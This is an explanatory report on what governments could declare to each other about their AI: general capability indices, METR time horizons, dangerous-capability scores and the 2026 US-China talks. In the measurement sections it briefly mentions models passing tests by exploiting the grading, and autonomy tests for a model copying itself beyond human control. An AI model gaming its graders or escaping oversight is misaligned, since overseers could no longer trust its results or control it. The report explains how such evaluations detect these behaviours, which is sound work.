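# What states could declare about their AI: general capability indices and dangerous-capability scores

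## What a state AI declaration is and what could go in it

A state AI declaration is a statement about artificial intelligence, with agreed contents, that one government gives to one or more others. It might list data centres, accidents or safety rules. It might also contain test scores showing how capable a country's AI systems are in general, or how much they could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power station's computers. No government has announced that it sends such scores to a rival. The idea comes from arms control, where states have for decades exchanged forms and tables about their laboratories and armies. It has practical relevance now because the United States and China opened talks in 2026 on the risks of advanced AI.

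Without such information, governments have to guess how capable a rival's AI is. A government that overestimates it may rush its own systems into service before they are ready, while one that underestimates it may overlook a danger that will spread beyond the rival's borders.

### Two declarations that states already make

Arms-control specialists count declarations among confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of conflict without limiting their arms. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, according to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In that act, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify each other of them and observe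 them, all voluntarily. Washington and Moscow had already taken such steps, setting up their crisis hotline in 1963 and agreeing in 1972 on rules for warships that meet at sea.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to fill part of that gap with yearly forms, which they extended in 1991 and revised in 2011. Each government is supposed to send its forms to a small UN office in Geneva by 15 April. The government names every laboratory that works at the highest level of biological containment, with its location, funding source, size of containment units and the kinds of microbe the staff handle. It also describes its biological defence programme, including the budget and sites. Other forms cover unusual outbreaks of disease, national laws, factories that make human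 vaccines, and any past offensive or defensive programme the state has run since 1946.

These forms show where the most dangerous work takes place and who funds it, but not how good the staff are at it, since states don't have to report how lethal or transmissible a strain is. The convention also has no routine way to check the answers, and only about half of the members file in a typical year. The Soviet Union filed its first returns in 1987 while running a vast secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. This suggests that forms alone offer little reassurance. The forms still help, because an unlisted laboratory needs an explanation once a state has filed a list of its sites.

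The states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted the Vienna Document, which covers conventional armies, in 1990 and have revised it several times. Every December the members exchange tables of their forces in Europe and Central Asia. For each brigade or regiment, a state gives the peacetime location, the place in the chain of command, and the numbers of personnel, tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces and helicopters. Further sheets give data on each type of weapon, such as a tank's gun calibre and unladen weight. Officers from other member states may visit a declared unit to check the table.

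A state can use this information to add up a neighbour's forces, compare them with its own, and notice when a regiment moves or grows. It does not learn what the neighbour intends. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops on its border, and Russia did not answer.

Both exchanges cover things that an official can count or find on a map. A test score for an AI system instead records performance, which depends on the test, who ran it and how hard they tried to get a good result. The military equivalent would be a table of how often each type of tank hits its target, which the Vienna Document does not require. A state that declared AI scores would therefore be going beyond both precedents.

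### Proposals to share AI test results

The suggestion that states might do so is at least three years old. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on the security risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023; a later UNIDIR study has the same title), list measures including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks and joint exercises. The last measure on the list is "dataset and evaluation sharing", where an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do.

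Shoker and colleagues argued that rivals might accept this even though states dislike agreements that expose their capabilities. They said research into making models perform better runs separately from research into making them safe, so governments could cooperate on safety while keeping their performance work to themselves. In their example, a model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure.

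The argument works for tests of whether a model refuses, but much less well for tests of what a model could do if it did not refuse, which matter most for catastrophe. If a government reports that its best model can break into a defended network without help, that is a performance result, and one that would clearly interest military planners. Shoker and colleagues also point out that most developers are companies, so either laboratories or governments could carry out the measures. For a declaration between states, a government must either obtain its companies' results or test their models itself.

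Puscas found that, at the United Nations, states with opposed positions on autonomous weapons all supported confidence-building measures for AI, though for different reasons. Pakistan, for instance, wanted the measures to complement binding rules, not replace them, while Türkiye wanted to give them priority as part of a step-by-step approach. There had been little discussion of what the measures would contain. Puscas therefore drew up a tentative list of narrow and broad measures and asked governments, in a workshop and a survey, how acceptable each would be and how much difference it would make.

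Ian Reynolds's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for experts from several countries to build shared benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for AI in national security work. One would measure whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends to recommend escalation. Another would check that an early-warning system connected to nuclear forces performs as expected and has circuit breakers against an accidental launch. These benchmarks would test a system's reliability and tendencies in a particular job, but not how capable a country's AI is overall or how much it could help a terrorist. Reynolds acknowledges that states may hide systems that perform badly to protect their reputations, or may stay out altogether to avoid disclosing what they have.

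A stricter proposal sets its limits by training compute rather than capability scores. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to be lethal if anyone builds it soon. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. This is arms control in the strict sense, since it limits what states may build. The paper proposes reaching these limits in stages, starting from the present situation.

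Scher and colleagues chose to limit computation because inspectors can verify it. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which states can trace and watch. They concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. They also expect the same amount of computation to yield stronger models every year, as algorithms and data improve. A fixed limit would therefore allow stronger models over time, and the parties would need another measure to see how much stronger. A possible measure appears in the draft's chart of existing models and the computation used to train them. The chart also gives each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests that a private testing firm maintains.

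### Where the diplomacy stands

Declarations by the United States and China would matter most. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

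President Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Expectations were modest. Before the first meeting, the analyst Paul Triolo thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Just before Xi's state visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

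The summit closed on 25 September "without a formal AI agreement", according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet with two modest outcomes on AI: a standing dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese side announced the same two outcomes, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them.

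The two governments used different terms for what they had agreed to discuss. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reported that both sides had adopted the phrase, but Beijing's list has an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The OSCE addressed a similar problem in 2013, when its first set of measures for cyber security included a voluntary exchange of national terminology lists, with an agreed glossary as the longer-term goal. A declaration of test scores would need something similar before any scores were exchanged, because two governments that define "frontier model" differently will report on different models.

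The talks have since moved a little closer to testing. According to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in prepared remarks on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They would be sharing methods rather than results, but this would still be a sensible first step, since a score means little to a reader who does not know the test. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

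The nearest thing to a shared score so far is a joint test by two allies. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an Anthropic model's biological, cyber and other abilities before its release and published their findings. There is no public sign of anything similar between rival states.

### The two kinds of score

The broadest thing a state could declare is the general capability of its AI. A general capability index combines a model's results on tests from many fields, such as mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning, into one number. A time horizon measures much the same thing with work tasks instead of exam questions. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A state might declare the index score of the most capable model in the country, or that the model finishes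 tasks of a certain number of hours half the time. Other governments would learn something new from this only if a company or ministry held a stronger model that it had not released, because they can buy access to models already on sale and run the tests themselves.

Dangerous-capability scores are narrower, each measuring one ability that could contribute to large-scale harm. In biology, testers may measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with ordinary tools alone. In cyber operations, they may have a model attack a practice network and record how far it gets. Autonomy tests check whether a model could act outside human control, for example by copying itself to other computers. Many developers set a capability threshold in advance, a level at which extra precautions are required. A state could declare only that no model in the country has crossed the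 threshold, without giving a score. A high score need not mean that the public can use the ability, because developers add safeguards that stop users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities or stop the model from acting on them. A declaration could cover these safeguards too.

The two older exchanges are rough parallels. A general index is somewhat like the Vienna Document's tables on armies, since neighbouring states read it as a measure of strength. Dangerous-capability scores are closer in purpose to the biological forms, because they draw attention to where a disaster might come from.

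### Three questions to ask of a score

A rival can learn about relative military strength from a score if the score would give a competent defence ministry reason to revise its estimate of who would win a conflict or how long a lead would last. A count of tanks easily meets this test. The military effect of AI also depends on weapons programmes, chips, data and training, so a high score may change the estimate a great deal or hardly at all.

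Reassurance about catastrophe addresses a different fear. A government may worry that a neighbour's AI will help a terrorist group make a pathogen, or will escape its developers' control, even if it doesn't expect the neighbour to attack. A score reassures if it gives the reader good grounds to think such an event less likely. The reader has to believe the number, and also that a low result reflects a weak model rather than poor elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance with tools, prompts and computing time. The Soviet returns of 1987 show that a declaration nobody can check provides little reassurance.

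A declaration can also hurt the state that makes it, by revealing how far ahead or behind the state is, how its laboratories test, which weaknesses remain in its models, or that it owns a model worth stealing. The states in the Vienna Document could accept a similar drawback partly because satellites already showed each side where most of the other's regiments were. Satellites cannot show the score of an unreleased model, so a government that declares that score may be giving its rival information that the rival could not lawfully get any other way.

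## General capability indices: how one number is made from many tests

The simplest declaration, a government's score for its best AI model on one well-known test, would give other governments little information, because a test covers one field and separates models only within a certain range of ability. OpenAI's early systems GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and note that most tests reach saturation, becoming too easy to tell strong models apart, within years or even months.

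A general capability index combines the results of many tests into one number. Some indices average the results of a fixed list of tests, so two countries that wanted comparable numbers would both have to run every test on the list. Others estimate a model's underlying ability from whatever tests it has been given, so countries could use different tests, provided that enough models had been given both sets.

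### Estimating ability from different tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the estimating approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Examiners use the method to compare pupils who sat different papers. The central formula is:

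expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is the test's steepness, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). This S-shaped curve turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and −1 into 27%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 has α(C − D) = 0.1 × (150 − 140) = 1, so it should score 73%. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%.

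Steepness describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Two tests in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their steepness is 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but models approach the maximum score on it sooner.

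Epoch has only the scores and must work backwards to C, D and α. This lets it compare models that took different tests, as an example with three invented models shows. Ash took only an easy test and scored 50%. Cedar took only a hard test and scored 73%. Birch took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Both tests have a steepness of 0.1. Birch's scores put its capability 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 30 points harder. Ash's score puts it level with the easy test, and Cedar's puts it 10 points above the hard one. Cedar is therefore 40 points ahead of Ash, although they took no test in common.

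The comparison between Ash and Cedar depends on Birch's scores. If Birch's developer had trained it on the easy test's questions, Birch's 88% would be too high, the hard test would look harder than it is, and Cedar's lead over Ash would grow, even though the developers of Ash and Cedar had done nothing wrong.

Real data contain many such links. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs, and left out models with scores on three tests or fewer. Epoch's current index covers 41 tests. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since a score near zero or 100% shows only that the test was much too hard or much too easy for the model. Epoch publishes each estimate with a 90% interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the formula is right.

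Test scores don't determine the index's zero point or the size of its unit. The formula would predict the same scores if Epoch added 50 to every C and D, or if it multiplied every C and D by ten and divided every α by ten. Someone therefore has to choose two reference values, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its steepness at 1, and GPT-5 then scored 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. For the public index, Epoch instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, specifies GPT-5's medium setting.

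These two models have no margin of error because their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch warns in its FAQ that a model's value may shift when new results enter the calculation, even if the model's own scores have not changed, and that Epoch may revisit the fixed points. A state that declared an index value would therefore have to give the date of the calculation. It might do better to declare the model's scores on several tests already in the index, because other governments could then place the model on the scale themselves and recalculate its position later.

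### Averaging a fixed list of tests

Artificial Analysis, the firm whose index the draft treaty on superintelligence used in its chart of models, averages scores from a fixed list of tests. Version 5.0.1 of the index, described in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Share | What the model has to do |
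|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for business projects with thousands of files |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office workflows across simulated business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions from long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change the code of open-source projects |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Finish tasks on a computer's command line |
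| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Finish scientific tasks on the command line |
| | CritPt v2 | 10% | Solve hard problems with numerical or symbolic answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts without inventing any |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 hard questions of knowledge and reasoning |

*AA Intelligence Index*, by Raschka, reports that Mistral Large 4, a French model, scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, an average of 26.0. Some of the inputs take more work to calculate. For AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare pairs of submissions, and the firm converts their verdicts into a chess-style rating. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a model rated 1,500 earns half the available credit.

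A reader can see what goes into this number and how much each part counts, which is harder with Epoch's index because its weights are derived from the data. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that slightly older model a score of 57, against a median of 44 for comparable models.

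Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis replaces tests when they saturate, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. In mid-August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an updated version of a Chinese model, scored 53, according to a comparison on Willison's blog (Willison 2026). The firm then changed several tests in steps. When it announced version 4.3 of the index, the same model scored 36, though it had not become worse, and the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. An earlier revision, to version 4.0, cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* in the trade publication The Decoder.

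A foreign ministry that received "53" in August and "36" in October, with no version number, could easily conclude that the other country had lost ground or was hiding something. The blogger datamager has demonstrated a remedy by refitting the firm's published results with a method like Epoch's, which puts all versions on one scale. Datamager also proposes that an index include at least three tests whose difficulty exceeds the best current model's ability, give no test more than 40% of the measurement, and drop any test likely to saturate within six months. Only two tests in the refitted data were harder than the best model's ability level.

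### An American institute scores a Chinese model

The US government has already used an index of this kind to measure a rival country's AI without that country's help. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models for the government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so CAISI installed it on rented American servers. CAISI (2026) published the results on 1 May.

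The evaluation used nine tests across five fields. Two were not public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software tools in a different programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that its makers call "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI ran three American models for comparison.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
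|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| | PortBench (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
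| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall estimate | | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The scores in the last row come from a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch's. CAISI treats each question as a test with its own difficulty and gives them all the same steepness. It then scales the result so that a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 400-point lead therefore means nine times the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 12.5 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

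The percentages in the table look closer together than that. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, one model scored 79% and the other 46%, so their odds of success differ by a factor of only about 4.4. This is partly because a test mixes tasks of very different difficulty, including some that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can, and these pull the averages together.

CAISI converted DeepSeek V4 Pro's score into a time lag by finding the American model it most resembled. That was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's report presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. If each government had declared the figure it preferred, their declarations would have differed by about six months for the same publicly available model.

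The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and is close in the natural sciences. It falls well behind on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI weighted the fields equally, and the tests equally within each field. On the nine tests in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test would each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, so the three tests with the large gap would make up half the weight. The estimate may have drawn on more tests than these, though, since CAISI used 16 for its chart of progress over time.

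CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which guards against cherry-picking. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to show that it was running the model properly. Non-public tests have an advantage too, since a developer cannot train a model on questions it has not seen. Epoch mentions some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than others do, in which case public scores would understate the gap.

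But choosing tests in advance does not make them a fair sample of what AI can do, and readers have to trust the tester on the two that are not public. CAISI had published no detailed description of PortBench when it released the score, so DeepSeek could not check whether its model had failed for some trivial reason. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the private results with caution and remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda. A Chinese official would have even more reason to discount the evaluation. The objection applies equally to any state that declares scores from its own secret tests.

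Scores also depend on smaller choices of method. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because it uses different instructions and supporting software and lets models generate a different amount of text. It estimated the DeepSeek model's 32% on the cyber test from a subset of the tasks.

### How large is the gap between the United States and China?

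CAISI's text puts the American lead over China at roughly eight months, but its chart fits a separate trend line for each country. The Decoder read the chart as showing a widening gap, and so did Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. The Decoder contrasted this with the Artificial Analysis index, in which the gap had stayed roughly constant. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, had concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had closed almost completely.

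Part of this disagreement may come from whether the gap is measured in points or in months. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.35 points a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. If a country had stayed eight months behind, its gap in points would have doubled from about 0.23 to 0.46.

The choice of tests probably accounts for more. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber skills alone. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. The lag on CAISI's own tests also looked shorter by the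 summer. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by scaling01, reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. But when CAISI and AISI jointly tested it on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. People could therefore have quoted accurate figures about the same model in the same month to argue either that China had caught up or that it had not.

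So there is probably no single correct size for the gap. Most of these measurements put the best Chinese models released in the first half of 2026 months rather than years behind, but the number of months varies. None covers models that companies or governments have not released.

### What a point is worth

Even if two governments agreed on the tests, the version and the tester, they would still have to decide what a difference of ten points means. Epoch says its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that a value means nothing on its own and that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

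The claim that the steps are equal depends on Epoch's choice of S-shaped curve. If three models score 50%, 88% and 99% on one test, the logistic curve places them at 0, 2.0 and 4.6, so the second step is about 30% larger than the first. Statisticians in educational testing also use an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, which is hard to tell apart from the logistic with ordinary exam data. That curve places the models at 0, 1.17 and 2.33, so the two steps are nearly the same size. Both curves rank the models in the same order, but only the logistic curve shows progress speeding up between the second and the third.

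CAISI's version has a more definite unit than Epoch's because it gives every task the same steepness, so a 200-point gain triples the odds of success on any task. In Epoch's index, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. CAISI's method assumes that all tasks separate strong from weak models equally well, which is seldom true of real tests. Its unit also measures only success on CAISI's tasks. Tripling the odds of solving a puzzle need not triple anything a government cares about, such as how fast a laboratory designs a drug or a ministry analyses satellite images.

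For this reason, general capability may have no proper unit. Temperature has one because physicists found a quantity that behaves the same way in every thermometer, but nobody has found such a quantity for general capability. Music examiners can place a grade-eight pianist above a grade-four pianist, but it would be odd to ask whether the gap between them equals the gap between grade four and a beginner. On this view, an index can rank models, but the distances between their scores largely result from how the index is calculated.

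That objection is strong against claims like "twice as capable" or "progress has doubled", but weaker against the ranking, which seems to reflect something real. On tests with more than 40 scores, the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted accounted for 81% of the variation in models' results on average, using only one number for each model. The same number also tracked the models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete. One number therefore carries a good deal of information, though these results don't show that it is enough.

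Measuring a lag in months also avoids much of the objection. To say that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, CAISI needed only to find the older American model that it matched, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change which model that was. A state that wants others to be able to interpret its declared level might therefore do better to name a comparable public model than to give a number of points.

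The index depends on which tests go into it, whatever curve is used. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that, under their method, splitting one test into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence without adding any new information. Most models score close to zero on the newest and hardest tests, so the calculation tends to overstate how hard those tests are.

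*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilds Epoch's index with extra tests and places human test-takers on the same scale. Its one-number version gave different values from Epoch's. The lab had dropped eight tests that humans find easy, and it treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker, whereas Epoch takes the model's best score on each test. The lab's data contained only 6% of the possible scores. When the lab estimated four separate skills per model, the scores alone could not determine a single answer and repeated runs gave different solutions, so it had to add assumptions, such as that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last.

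A rival government would perhaps most like to learn from a series of declared scores whether the other side's progress had suddenly sped up. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such accelerations on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace had not changed. In the real data, they found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since about April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Part of this apparent jump may come from the many new reasoning tests that developers brought out around that time.

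## Task length as a measure of general capability

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, measured in hours of human work, because hours are familiar and index points have no meaning outside their index. For each model, it gives the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing and the length that it has an 80% chance of completing.

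### From human hours to a curve

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. If one expert needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8), rather than the five an ordinary average would give. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

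The AI then attempts each task, typically six or eight times, inside a program that gives it tools and returns their results. METR adjusts this program beforehand on a small, separate set of tasks. It also looks for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the grading instead of doing the work.

Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results. It uses the same S-shaped function σ as the Epoch index, but the difficulty of a task now comes from the human timing instead of from other models' scores:

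chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR fits h and β to the model's passes and fails. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts three times as much as a single task, not nine times.

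The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.7. One divided by 0.7 is about 1.43, and a quarter raised to that power is about 0.138. The 80% horizon is therefore about 2.2 hours. The whole curve looks like this:

| Human time for the task | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 2.2 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
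|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 96% | 87% | 80% | 62% | 50% | 34% |

If the slope were 1.4 instead, the 80% horizon would be about six hours. Two governments that both declared "16 hours" might therefore have models that differ nearly threefold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

### What the hours do not mean

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model can work unattended. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

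The 50% is also easy to misread. It is an average across tasks, and a model's runs on any one task usually all succeed or all fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data in October 2026, found this pattern typical. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs had been independent.

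This affects what a horizon implies about reliability. Zhao cites another analysis, by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon at which a model succeeds four times out of four was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If attempts were independent, each with the success probability given by the curve, a slope of 0.7 would make it about eleven times shorter. So a model is more reliable on the tasks it can do, and retrying tasks it fails helps less, than "50%" suggests.

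An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job that fills a working day. METR compares its figure to what a new hire or remote contractor could do without knowing the project, and an experienced employee works much faster on familiar material. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

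### When the tasks ran out

Finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires enough tasks that the model fails. METR therefore enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None of those 31 was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

The suite still saturated quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, along with a notice that measurements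 above 16 hours were unreliable.

The upper end of that interval for Opus 4.6 is about twelve times its lower end. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace, that range covers about 13 months of progress, which is more than the eight-month gap CAISI estimated between American and Chinese models. METR can tell two models apart better than their separate intervals imply, because the models take the same tasks and their estimates share much of the error. But a government that received a single declared horizon from a rival, and had not tested a model of its own on the same tasks, would face the full uncertainty.

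### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's answer to this problem, a new suite with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

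Earlier estimates of the doubling time varied with the starting year and the tasks. On the original suite, it was about seven months for 2019 to 2025. On the 228-task suite, METR found 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The corresponding figures on the original suite were 165 and 109 days. The new figure of about 110 days falls within this range. It is also based on less reliable measurements than the early ones, since Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimated.

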